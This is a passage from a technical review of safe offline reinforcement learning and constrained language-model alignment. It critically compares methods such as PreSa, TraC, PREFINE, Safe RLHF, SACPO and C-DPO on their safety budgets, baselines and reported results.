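| BC-Safe | Trajectories sorted by true cost | 0.34 at 0.75 | 0.52 at 0.82 | 0.18 at 0.58 | 31 |
| PreSa | Preferences and safety labels | 0.25 at 1.23 | 0.41 at 0.81 | 0.32 at 0.51 | 31 |
| Binary Alignment | One label: safe and preferred, or not | 0.03 at 1.22 | 0.23 at 1.27 | 0.00 at 0.09 | 28 |
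| Cloning of safe segments | Safety labels | 0.38 at 1.34 | 0.53 at 2.11 | 0.10 at 0.17 | 21 |
| Safe RLHF with CDT | Learned reward and cost models | 0.32 at 1.70 | 0.59 at 1.49 | 0.37 at 1.25 | 12 |

PreSa and BC-Safe were safe on the same number of tasks. PreSa earned clearly more reward in MetaDrive and less in the other two suites. Matching BC-Safe on safety is a good result for a method that uses much less information, but it differs from what the paper claims.

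The comparison also omits TraC, although the same three researchers had already published it. TraC had a higher average reward than PreSa in every suite, by 0.15 to 0.21, and was safe on three more tasks. The two methods are similar enough that this difference gives a rough idea of how much recorded rewards and costs help.

PreSa is much safer than the other methods that learn from feedback. Cloning works far worse on safe segments than on whole safe trajectories, probably in part because a segment can be labelled safe even if its trajectory later goes over budget. The cloned policy may then learn the start of a dangerous manoeuvre.

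The last row of the table is relevant to whether to learn a cost model. Safe RLHF is a method for language models that fits a reward model and a cost model to human feedback, then uses them to train a policy. Gong and colleagues adapted it to control tasks by using CDT to train the policy. The adapted version was safe on only 12 tasks, compared with 31 for PreSa.

But CDT was safe on only 21 tasks even with the true rewards and costs. It was safe on nine fewer with learned models, so the models account for only nine of the 19 tasks that separate it from PreSa. CDT also has no Lagrange multiplier. A fairer comparison would test PreSa against a learned cost model combined with an offline method that is reliable when it has the true costs.

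PreSa needs fewer labels than the main experiment suggests. On BulletSafetyGym, its average cost fell from 2.01 with 100 pairs of segments to 1.09 with 500, 0.84 with 2,000 and 0.81 with 10,000, while its reward stayed between 0.41 and 0.43.

### PreSa with human feedback

Gong and colleagues ran their small study with real people in a simple driving simulator. The car had to cross an intersection in one task and make a U-turn in the other, as fast as possible without colliding.

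People watched pairs of drives and gave three kinds of feedback in separate rounds: which drive did the task better, whether each drive was safe, and which was better overall. PreSa learned from the first two kinds. The contrastive method of Hejna and colleagues learned from the overall preferences alone, and the adapted Safe RLHF was a second baseline. Human evaluators then judged drives from the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each drive.

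| Method | Safe drives, intersection | Safe drives, U-turn | Task completion relative to PreSa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 1.00 |
| Contrastive method, overall preferences | 80% | 73% | 0.91 |
| Safe RLHF with CDT | 70% | 55% | 0.87 |

The evaluators saw ten drives per method from each of three seeds. If that means 30 drives on each task, PreSa's lead over the contrastive method is about five more safe drives out of 60, which could easily be chance. Its lead over Safe RLHF is more than twice as large and harder to dismiss as chance, although drives by the same trained policy aren't fully independent.

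Gong and colleagues take the first comparison as evidence that people should judge safety and performance separately. But PreSa also received more information, since it had a preference and two safety labels for each pair, while the other method had only a preference. An experiment that gave both methods the same number of judgements would better test whether the separation helps.

The study has no safe-cloning baseline, although the safety labels would have been enough to build one. Even PreSa's policies drove unsafely about 15% of the time. The experiment had no set budget, so we can't say whether that rate counts as success.

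### PREFINE's claim of retained reward

Verma and colleagues aim to keep the reference policy's expected reward unchanged while bringing its cost within budget, and they say that PREFINE maintains "expert-level task performance". They tested it on 12 tasks. These are averages of their results:

| Method | SafetyGymnasium (7 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (5) | Safe tasks, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.83 at 6.71 | 0.93 at 4.17 | 0 |
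| PREFINE | 0.66 at 0.22 | 0.63 at 0.56 | 11 |
| SafeDICE | 0.53 at 0.59 | 0.54 at 0.82 | 10 |
| CPQ | 0.21 at 0.88 | 0.08 at 0.18 | 10 |
| Preference learning without imitation (PPL) | 0.37 at 0.69 | 0.54 at 1.34 | 7 |
| Cloning of the preferred trajectories | 0.52 at 3.25 | 0.64 at 0.59 | 6 |

PREFINE made the reference policies much safer, cutting costs by at least 73% on every task, but it also lowered their reward. Average reward fell by about a fifth in SafetyGymnasium and about a third in BulletSafetyGym. Only two of the 12 policies kept more than 90% of their original reward. On a task where a ball rolls along a track, reward dropped from 0.95 to 0.41.

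One PREFINE policy also exceeded the cost budget. On a task where a car had to drive in a circle, it earned a reward of 0.54 at a cost of 1.23. SafeDICE earned 0.62 on the same task and stayed within budget.

Losing reward isn't always a flaw in the method, since the reference policy may have earned its reward by exceeding the budget. The delivery robot has to give up 4.5 of its 10 units of reward to meet its budget, whichever algorithm trains it. To judge PREFINE fairly, we need to know how much reward other safe policies have earned on the same tasks.

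In TraC's comparison, the best safe methods earned rewards of 0.63 on the hopping task and 0.66 on the swimming task, while PREFINE earned 0.66 and 0.62. The reference policies' rewards of 0.93 and 0.94 may therefore be unattainable within the budget. On the running cheetah task, however, CDT earned 1.0 while incurring almost no cost, so PREFINE's lower reward of 0.86 was avoidable.

CDT stayed within budget on all five tasks with a speed limit, averaging a reward of 0.81 at a cost of 0.41. PREFINE averaged a reward of 0.76 at a cost of 0.20. The two papers use slightly different budgets, but PREFINE has no clear advantage over CDT, the older method. However, PREFINE uses only 120 trajectories and a reference policy, whereas CDT trains on the full dataset with every reward and cost.

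### Problems with PREFINE's baselines

Verma and colleagues left out BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian, as they did in their timing test. In TraC's results, BCQ-Lagrangian exceeded the budget on eight of the 12 tasks and BEAR-Lagrangian on 11, which suggests that PREFINE would have outperformed both overall.

On the other four tasks, however, BCQ-Lagrangian was safe and earned more reward than PREFINE. The largest difference was on a task where a simple robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. BCQ-Lagrangian earned 0.71 and PREFINE earned 0.40, though BCQ-Lagrangian's cost of 0.98 was only just within budget.

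TraC is missing too. Verma and colleagues justify this by saying that TraC actively rebalances its data "via relabeling and querying" and so addresses a different problem. That doesn't match Gong and colleagues' description, in which TraC sorts a fixed dataset by its recorded total rewards and costs, without collecting new labels. PREFINE's experiments sort the same datasets by the same two totals.

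TraC and PREFINE differ mainly in how much data they use. TraC normally trains on every over-budget trajectory, while PREFINE uses only 20. TraC could have been trained on the same 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories as PREFINE, which would have shown whether PREFINE works better with scarce data. On the 12 shared tasks, TraC with its usual data was safe on 10 and PREFINE on 11, with almost the same average reward.

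The cloning baseline of Verma and colleagues looks suspiciously weak in SafetyGymnasium. On the five tasks with a speed limit, the cloned policies had costs of 3.2 to 5.2, while BC-Safe had costs of 0.04 to 1.07 on those tasks in TraC's comparison. The trajectories that Verma and colleagues cloned were well within budget, with average total costs of 10 to 26 against budgets of 30 to 50.

A possible explanation is that the best safe runs stay just below the speed limit, so a policy that copies them imperfectly breaks the limit at many steps. Such errors would be common with only 100 trajectories to learn from. Whatever the cause, PREFINE's large lead over cloning in this suite depends on an unusually poor cloning baseline. In BulletSafetyGym, where cloning worked properly, the two methods were practically tied.

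Results for CPQ also vary widely between papers. On a task where a car drives down a track, CPQ's reward is 0.95 in TraC's comparison and −0.18 in PREFINE's. The first policy was over budget and the second was safe, so different budgets or settings may explain part of the gap. Still, a gap this large makes it risky to rank methods by combining scores from separate papers.

PREFINE's budgets are another obstacle to comparison. The text gives them as 30, 40 and 50 for all tasks, while the standard BulletSafetyGym budgets are 10, 20 and 40. Under the standard budgets, the same total cost would give a normalised cost 2.2 times as high, so PREFINE's circling car would go from 1.23 to about 2.7. In SafetyGymnasium, using the standard budgets would raise the normalised cost by only about 12%.

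The appendix contradicts the text by listing BulletSafetyGym limits of 40 to 140, one for each task. On all five tasks, the average cost of the supposedly unsafe trajectories is below the listed limit. For the car on the track, the safe and unsafe sets have the same average cost, 34.84. These are probably errors in the table rather than the experiments, but they make it hard to tell what counted as unsafe.

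### A violation hidden in an average

All three papers average each task's cost over several budgets, which hides at least one real violation. PreSa's normalised cost on a task where a drone flies in a circle averages 0.72, so the main table lists it as safe. For this task, Gong and colleagues also published the results for each budget:

| Budget | Normalised cost | Total cost | Normalised reward |
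|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 13.4 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 11.0 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 11.6 | 0.54 |

PreSa exceeded the tightest budget by 34%. It behaved almost identically under all three budgets, although it trained on different safety labels for each, so a designer who raised the budget from 20 to 40 would have gained nothing. On the three other tasks with published results for each budget, PreSa met every budget but used less than a third of the loosest one.

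An average across budgets can hide a large violation of the tightest one. When each budget is twice the previous one, a policy with the same total cost under all of them can exceed the tightest by 71% while its cost divided by budget still averages 1. If that average is above 0.58, such a policy must be over the tightest budget. Five of TraC's eight BulletSafetyGym averages are above 0.58.

The averages alone don't show whether TraC broke the tightest budget on those tasks. TraC sorts the data again for each budget, which should make its policy more cautious when the budget is tight.

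The error ranges in the TraC paper don't help, because they appear to leave out the differences between budgets. BC-All ignores the budget, so its normalised cost should be about four times as high under the tightest budget as under the loosest. But for the circling drone, the paper reports an average of 3.03 with a range of only ±0.29. Separate results for each budget would settle the matter, and the experiments already produced them.

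### Newer methods that estimate cost

Newer offline methods that estimate cost do much better than BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian, and on the limited evidence available they do about as well as TraC. So the poor results of those two methods don't show that offline methods have to avoid estimating cost.

LexiSafe averaged a reward of 0.61 on seven BulletSafetyGym tasks and stayed within budget on all of them. TraC averaged between 0.56 and 0.66, depending on which seven of the suite's eight tasks are counted. If the budgets were similar, the two methods earned about the same reward.

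On this suite, O3SRL kept its average cost within a budget of 5 on all eight tasks, a stricter test than the one TraC passed. Its developers could check their choice of multipliers in a simulator, but the developers of the direct methods had similar help with their settings.

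## What the labels say about cost, and what they leave out

In the benchmark experiments, direct methods learn from labels derived from recorded costs. A label shows which behaviour was safer, or whether a trajectory was over budget, but not by how much, and a budget on average cost depends on those amounts.

### How recorded cost becomes a label

When Gong and colleagues sort trajectories for TraC with a budget of 20, they give those that cost 21 and 200 the same weight in the undesirable set. Trajectories that cost 0 and 19 both count as safe. Among the safe trajectories, TraC prefers those with the highest reward, which may be the closest to the budget.

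In PREFINE's experiments, Verma and colleagues use the costs both to split the trajectories at the threshold and to rank the unsafe ones, drawing their 20 examples from the bottom 100 of that ranking. Someone with only human judgements would have to ask people for the ranking as well.

Gong and colleagues point out that PreSa's scaled-down threshold for short segments is stricter than the original limit, because a trajectory whose segments all stay within their thresholds must stay within the total. But a safe trajectory can contain unsafe segments. If the budget is 20 over 1,000 steps, the threshold for a 50-step segment is 1. A robot that hits one hazard at a cost of 5 uses a quarter of its budget, but the segment containing the hit is labeled unsafe.

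In these benchmarks, the cost information is now in the labels. Human labels remove the need to measure cost, but a person who labels a drive unsafe must still have some limit in mind.

### Why an ordering can't set a budget

Suppose people compare the robot's deliveries and always judge the slow one safer. They would give the same answers whether a fast delivery cost 0.4, 4 or 400. With a budget of 1 per delivery, the best policy is very different in each case:

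| Cost of a fast delivery | Best share of fast deliveries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 10 |
| 4 | 25% | 5.5 |
| 400 | 0.25% | 4.015 |

A method that learns only from these comparisons has to produce the same policy in all three cases. Consistent comparisons push it towards always driving slowly, which earns a reward of 4. That gives up 6 units of reward in the first case, 1.5 in the second and almost none in the third. An ordering is therefore most useful for dangers so serious that the best policy hardly ever risks them.

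In practice, training may stop before the robot gives up fast driving altogether. How much fast driving remains depends on the length of training, α and any imitation term. None of these is in units of cost, so a designer can't calculate which settings will produce an average cost of 1.

Safety labels do include a threshold, but no threshold leads to the best policy, which drives fast a quarter of the time. With any threshold below 4, every fast delivery is unsafe, and the labels again favour always driving slowly. With a threshold of 4 or more, every delivery is safe, and nothing in the labels stops the robot from always driving fast.

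### A limit on each trajectory or on the average

The threshold fails because it applies to each trajectory separately, while the budget limits the average cost. When both are 4, a policy can exceed the budget even though 90% of its trajectories are labeled safe, if those cost 0 and the other 10% cost 50, for a mean of 5. Another policy can meet the budget with only half its trajectories labeled safe, if those cost 0 and the rest cost 6, for a mean of 3. Choosing the policy with more safe labels would select the one that exceeds the budget.

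If every trajectory is within the budget, the average cost must be too. If some trajectories exceed it, a designer can bound the average only by knowing the highest cost a trajectory can have. For example, if the highest possible cost is 50 and the budget is 4, up to 8% of trajectories can be unsafe when the safe ones have zero cost, but none can be when the safe ones use the whole budget.

The TraC and PREFINE papers both define their goal as a limit on expected cost, but they sort trajectories individually. If the policy reproduces the safe trajectories accurately, this approach is cautious because it leaves part of the budget unused. That caution is a drawback only when occasional high-cost trajectories are acceptable and earn more reward.

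People may also disagree about the limit, so the budget depends on how the designer combines their labels. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers users who share a cost function but tolerate different total costs, and defines their consensus as the most permissive limit. For example, if three people tolerate costs of 5, 10 and 40, all three object to a trajectory only if it costs more than 40, so requiring everyone to object in effect sets the budget at 40. A majority vote would set it at 10, and acting on any objection would set it at 5.

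### Changing the budget

With an online Lagrangian method, a designer can change the budget by changing d in the multiplier's update and resuming training. The multiplier and the policy then adjust, using the same cost signal as before. The policy has to change even if the optimal multiplier stays the same. For example, if the delivery robot's budget rises from 1 to 2, the optimal multiplier stays at 1.5, but the best share of fast deliveries rises from a quarter to a half.

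With TraC or PREFINE, the designer has to sort the data again and retrain to change the cost threshold. This takes little effort if the dataset records costs. Verma and colleagues tried thresholds of 30, 40 and 50, and PREFINE's cost rose slightly as the threshold rose, so the new sorting affected the policy.

If people supplied the safety labels, they have to recheck every trajectory they labeled safe when the budget is tightened, and every one they labeled unsafe when it is loosened. Preference comparisons stay valid because they never depended on the budget. Learning a cost model from the same safety labels doesn't avoid the rechecking. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the limit on the learned cost is fixed at zero, so there is no scale on which to set a new budget.

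A third option is to make the budget an input to the policy. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, do this with a cost critic that estimates the lowest future cost still achievable after each action. The policy may take an action only if that estimate fits within the remaining budget. In the simplest version, the agent subtracts each cost from the budget as it occurs and adjusts for discounting.

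Suppose the delivery robot makes four deliveries per episode, with a budget of 4 and no discounting. It can make one fast delivery, which uses up the budget, and must then make three slow ones. This earns an average reward of 5.5 per delivery, the best possible. If the budget rises to 8, the same trained policy can make two fast deliveries. But with one delivery per episode and a budget of 1, the rule forbids fast driving and the robot earns 4. When outcomes are random, subtracting the exact costs from the budget no longer guarantees that the robot stays within the limit, so Brahmanage and Kumar track a different quantity.

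They report that their method matched or outperformed existing ones on DSRL and on a ship-navigation task based on traffic in the Singapore Strait. But the method needs a recorded cost for every step and a cost critic accurate enough to identify which actions should be ruled out.

A policy that takes a budget as an input won't necessarily stay within it. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) on eight navigation tasks. CDT exceeded the budget at every cost target they tried, down to a fifth of the budget, and its actual cost barely changed with the target.

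### The case for judgements instead of numbers

This section has so far assumed that the recorded cost measures harm correctly, but often nobody has such a measure. The paper on preference-based constraint inference mentions uncomfortable driving manoeuvres, which are hard to quantify and partly a matter of opinion. Verma and colleagues describe an operation that succeeds even though some of the surgeon's actions were risky. In both driving and surgery, it is easier to compare two attempts than to score them.

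If the cost numbers are wrong, an algorithm that enforces a budget will enforce the wrong limit. Suppose the designer guesses that a fast delivery costs 4 when it really costs 8. If the robot drives fast a quarter of the time, the training log will show an average cost of 1, but the true average will be 2. The judgement that slow driving is safer is correct whether a fast delivery costs 4 or 8.

The problem is worse if the cost function leaves out a danger altogether. If it counts only collisions, a robot can speed past pedestrians with centimetres to spare and incur no cost. Raising the multiplier won't help, because it scales a cost that is zero. Someone watching the robot would call it unsafe at once. On this view, a rough limit on the actual danger is more useful than a precise limit on a cost that omits it.

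The argument for using safety labels is strong where harm is easy to recognise but hard to define. It is weaker for something like motor torque or the number of crashes, which an instrument can measure better than a person can judge. Labellers also make mistakes, and a method that learns directly from their labels learns those mistakes too.

The benchmark results can't show whether learning from human labels avoids the mistakes of a hand-written cost function, because the benchmark labels come from the cost function and repeat any mistake in it. PreSa's driving study did use human judgements, but it didn't compare PreSa with a method that used a hand-written cost. A better test would give a Lagrangian agent a plausible but incomplete cost function, train a direct method on human labels for the same task, and ask other people to judge both policies.

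A designer can also combine the two ideas by assigning a cost of 1 to each trajectory people judge unsafe and 0 to the rest. The expected cost is then the share of unsafe trajectories, so a budget of 0.05 allows one in twenty to be unsafe. The label and the budget now measure the same thing, but a scrape counts as much as a serious crash.

### What PreSa's bound covers

A designer with only offline data would like some assurance that the policy is safe before running it, whatever the source of the labels. PreSa's bound covers only how well the policy classifies segments like those in the dataset, and a policy can classify them well and still be dangerous.

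Suppose the robot that could also drive on the pavement has the same reference policy and α as before, and that half the recorded deliveries are slow and safe while the other half are fast and unsafe. Because PreSa subtracts the average score, only the ratio of slow to fast driving affects the result. A ratio of 361 to 1 gives an average probability of 0.95, which meets PreSa's usual requirement. One policy with this ratio drives slowly 99.7% of the time. Another drives on the pavement 96% of the time and slowly on almost all other trips. PreSa gives both policies the same score, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

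Starting from behaviour cloning makes the second policy unlikely, but the bound still allows it. LexiSafe's bound, by contrast, gives no guarantee for a policy that takes actions missing from the data.

The proof also assumes that the segments are independent. The experiments draw 20,000 segments per task from datasets that average about 2,000 trajectories. Many segments therefore share a trajectory, so together they provide less evidence than 20,000 independent segments would.

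### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming offer a guarantee about the training data instead of the policy. Their method needs two kinds of judgement: comparisons between short clips, and yes-or-no answers on whether each of 200 whole trajectories went over budget. It has five steps:

1. Networks learn from the comparisons to score how safe each state is.
2. The method scores each trajectory by averaging the scores of its states.
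3. Someone labels 200 trajectories, drawn at random from the whole dataset.
4. A statistical test checks whether at most 25% of the top-scoring 15% of trajectories are over budget. If they pass, the method tests larger selections in turn and stops at the first failure.
5. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the largest selection that passed. If none passed, the method reports that it has no certificate and clones a cautious selection anyway.

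The test judges a selection of trajectories from a random sample of labelled ones. Suppose the dataset has 2,000 trajectories, so the first selection has 300, and 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall inside it. To break the 25% limit, at least 76 of the 300 must be over budget. If exactly 76 were, the chance of finding four or fewer in a random 30 would be 8%. The method accepts a 10% risk of error, so it certifies the selection if it finds four or fewer. The chance of finding five or fewer would be 18%, so the method would not certify the selection if it found five. This calculation is exact because the dataset is finite and the size of the selection is known. It doesn't depend on how accurate the scores are, but it needs a random sample, correct labels and scores fixed before the draw.

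The 10% is the chance that the method issues a wrong certificate, not the chance that a certificate it has already issued is wrong. Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw thousands of times, and the chance of issuing a wrong certificate never exceeded 7.8%. But on a task with a running four-legged robot, fewer than 1% of draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. So a designer also needs to know how often the method would certify such a dataset, which can be estimated from the same 200 labels. If the selection is clean enough, more labels make a certificate more likely. On one navigation task, 360 labels would raise the chance of a certificate from 66% to 90%.

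The method selects whole trajectories because safe behaviour can depend on many steps in a row. Suppose 20% of recorded drives are careful throughout, and on the rest the driver is careful at each step with probability 0.7. A policy cloned from all the data is careful at 76% of steps, so it gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 0.4% of the time. A policy cloned from the careful drives alone makes no mistakes. Haroon and Fleming also used the true costs to give more weight to individual safe steps, and the resulting policies reached costs of 235 and 169 on two tasks with a budget of 20.

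### What the certificate achieved

On 15 SafetyGymnasium tasks, the cloned policies stayed within budget on 12. Cloning the trajectories that were truly within budget also succeeded on 12 and earned more reward on 13 of the 15, but it needed a label on every trajectory. The method of Hejna and colleagues, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, succeeded on only four when given the same comparisons. It was at a slight disadvantage because it didn't have the 200 labels, but the gap suggests that comparisons may be more useful for choosing data than for training a policy.

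The comparisons added little. When Haroon and Fleming trained a classifier on the 200 labels alone and used it to select the data, the policies were safe on 11 tasks. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with exact costs didn't improve the result. The exact costs that labels leave out may therefore not matter much for choosing which trajectories to imitate under one fixed budget.

The method issued certificates on only four of the 15 tasks, partly because it counts a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as a full violation. A selection can therefore fail the test and still produce a safe policy. The certified selections were useful to other algorithms. When trained on all the data, CDT had exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two of the four tasks, but it stayed within budget in all 36 runs after being retrained on the certified selections.

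However, a policy can exceed the budget even when most of its training trajectories don't. On the swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were over budget, well under the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even cloning only trajectories within budget gave a cost of 37. Small errors in imitation can take a policy into states that the recorded trajectories avoided.

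Haroon and Fleming computed all the comparisons and labels from the benchmark's true costs, so their results don't show how well the method would work if people provided them. They also ran the finished policies and counted the episodes that went over budget. Across the 15 tasks, they estimated the probability of an over-budget episode at 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies cloned from all the data. Yes-or-no labels are enough to estimate this probability, but to certify the average cost, which they managed on ten tasks, they needed the measured cost of each episode.

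## The same choice in training language models

Developers who want a language model to be helpful without producing harmful text face the same choice. They can learn a cost model and weight its output with a Lagrange multiplier, or train the language model directly on people's judgements. Costs are easier to model here than in offline control, because a response to a prompt can count as a single decision.

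### A response as one decision

The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. The response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so a cost model can score the finished text, and an error in that score doesn't grow. In control, small errors in each of the critic's targets can add up over a long task. Gong and colleagues call the language-model case a contextual bandit, the standard name for a series of separate decisions, each made with some information about the situation.

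Developers can also see what a new language model policy does without putting anyone at risk. A robot has to be driven to test its driving policy, but a language model can generate thousands of responses that nobody outside the lab reads, and the cost model can score them all. Training is therefore offline only in its use of human judgements. If the language model starts producing a new kind of harmful text, the multiplier will rise, as long as the cost model gives that text a high cost.

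Direct methods benefit too, because DPO compares responses to the same prompt, and developers can generate as many of these as they like. PREFINE had no such ready-made pairs.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to make language models more helpful. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn a high score while staying close to a reference policy. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two:

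1. Crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime. They label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. They compare responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons.
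4. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.
5. PPO trains the language model on both scores, with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost.

For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, the cost model's loss is

> −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term puts the responses in order. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, the same device that PbCRL uses for trajectories.

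Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Under the cost model, a response with a cost of −3 has a 4.7% chance of being harmful. But more than 4.7% of responses can be harmful when the average is −3. If 80% of responses have a cost of −6 and the other 20% have a cost of 9, the average is −3, but the 20% are almost certainly harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

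The multiplier's update differs slightly from PPO-Lagrangian's:

> log λ becomes log λ + ηλ × (average cost − d)

The average is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive but makes a small multiplier slow to grow. With η at 0.04, the value in the later rounds, an excess cost of 2 raises a multiplier of 1 to 1.08, but one of 0.1 only to 0.1008. If the model stays within budget for a long time and then becomes harmful, the penalty may take a while to grow back.

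*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset paper from a few months earlier, tried PPO-Lagrangian on the same language model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applied the Safe RLHF update to models that also process images.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model they chose partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers. They ran three rounds of training, each with new responses, new labels and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers.

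On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Based on human evaluators' choices between the models, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means evaluators would prefer the final model's response about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

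The results can't be attributed entirely to the multiplier, because each round also added new data. A cleaner test replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. With weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, the model improved on one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting responses below Safe RLHF's.

This is a little surprising, because a well-chosen fixed weight should match an adjusted one here. No fixed multiplier could single out the delivery robot's best mixture of fast and slow driving, but that example had no penalty for leaving a reference policy. With such a penalty, each multiplier has exactly one best policy, and the optimal multiplier gives the best policy within the budget. Dai and colleagues may not have tried the right fixed value, or adjusting the weight as training went on may have helped.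 In either case, adjusting the multiplier meant they didn't have to search for the right value.

Separating the two kinds of judgement also helped. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but gained much less in harmlessness. As in PreSa's driving study, separate judgements provide more information about each pair, which may explain part of the gain but can't explain the higher agreement.

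As in offline control, errors in the cost model's scores affect both the policy and the multiplier. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds ordered 74% to 76% of pairs correctly and classified 85% to 96% of responses correctly.

### Solving for the multiplier first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, object that updating the model and the multiplier in turn is unstable and takes a lot of computation. Their method keeps the multiplier but calculates it before training starts.

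The penalty for leaving the reference policy makes this possible. For a given λ, the best policy has the same form as in DPO's derivation, with r − λc in place of the reward. Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives a closed form for the dual function. Huang and colleagues write it in terms of a safety score that has to rise. With a cost and a budget instead, it is

> D(λ) = α E_x[ log E_y[ exp( (r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d)) / α ) ] ]

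Here x is a random prompt, y is a response to it from the reference policy and α is the weight of the penalty. The formula doesn't include the model being trained, so developers can sample responses from the reference policy, score them once and find the λ that minimises D. Because D is convex and has one variable per constraint, minimising it takes very little computation once the responses are scored.

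In the delivery example, fast driving can stand for a detailed but risky answer and slow driving for a cautious one. If the reference policy chooses each half the time and α is 6, the formula becomes

> D(λ) = 6 log[ ½ exp((10 − 3λ)/6) + ½ exp((4 + λ)/6) ]

This dual function is a smooth curve with its minimum at λ = 3.15, whereas the original had a sharp corner at its minimum. At that multiplier, the best policy chooses the risky answer a quarter of the time, so its average cost is 1, which equals the budget. The multiplier is higher than the earlier 1.5 because it also has to overcome the pull toward the reference policy.

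SDLA, the control method that solves for a multiplier on each batch, uses a similar formula, but only as an approximation. A language model generates every word of its response, so training can shift probability towards any response that the reference policy might give. Training can't always do the same for a robot's trajectories, because they also depend on events the robot doesn't control. The language model doesn't control its prompts either, so the average over prompts stays outside the logarithm.

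Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially under strict constraints. This error makes the model too cautious rather than too harmful. The error probably occurs because a strict constraint depends on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and a small sample may contain very few of them.

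There are then two ways to train the language model. MoCAN uses a reward model and a cost model to score both responses in a pair by r − λc, picks a winner at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and runs DPO on the labelled pairs. PECAN is for developers who have only comparisons. It runs DPO separately on the helpfulness and safety comparisons, then trains a third model using the log ratios of the first two in place of the scores, so the safety-trained model replaces the cost model.

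PECAN also partly solves the problem of setting a budget from comparisons, which reveal only differences in cost. Huang and colleagues require the new model to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin, so any unknown constant in the costs of all responses to a prompt cancels out. But the margin's units depend on how consistently people prefer one response to another, so a developer still can't use it to limit the amount of harm.

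They tested both versions on Alpaca-7B with about 27,000 training pairs from a public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. For a range of margins, the safety improvement they calculated before training closely matched MoCAN's improvement afterwards. Developers can therefore estimate what a margin will achieve before training a model. However, the Safe RLHF project's cost model both supplied the training scores and measured the improvement, so the test can't detect that model's mistakes.

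With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN was the safest method at any given level of helpfulness, ahead of DPO and Safe RLHF. However, the comparison used a series of MoCAN models and only one published model from the first round of Safe RLHF. MoCAN also relied on the reward and cost models that Safe RLHF had produced.

### Training for one goal at a time

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid training for both goals at once. Their method, SACPO, relies on the fact that the best policy splits into two factors:

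> π*(y|x) ∝ [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/α)] × exp(−λc(x, y)/α)

The part in square brackets, once rescaled, is the best policy for reward alone. Developers can therefore train for helpfulness first, then train for safety, using the resulting policy as the reference and a penalty weight of α/λ instead of α. In the delivery example, the first step raises the share of risky answers from 50% to 73%. With λ at 3.15, the second step lowers it to 25%, the same result as before.

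The two datasets need not share any prompts, and each step can use an algorithm that suits its data, such as DPO for comparisons or Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation for labels on single responses. In theory the order of the steps doesn't matter, but in practice each step only approximates its best policy, so the first step's errors carry over into the second.

SACPO uses a fixed multiplier, which the developer must supply. If the developer guesses 2 instead of 3.15, the model gives the risky answer 42% of the time and its average cost is 1.67 against a budget of 1. Wachi and colleagues suggest merging models to balance helpfulness and safety. This saves some training runs, but developers still have to find the right balance. They report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful than Safe RLHF did. They also criticise Safe RLHF for exaggerated safety, meaning harmless but unhelpful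 responses.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) presents C-DPO, which searches for the Lagrange multiplier. Wachi and colleagues point out that C-DPO has to apply DPO again as the multiplier changes. It is therefore a direct method that still has the nested optimisation Verma and colleagues attribute to Lagrangian methods. Liu, Zheng and Sun claim that C-DPO achieves significantly higher rewards than a version of safe RLHF under the same constraint.

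### SafeDPO: reordering the pairs

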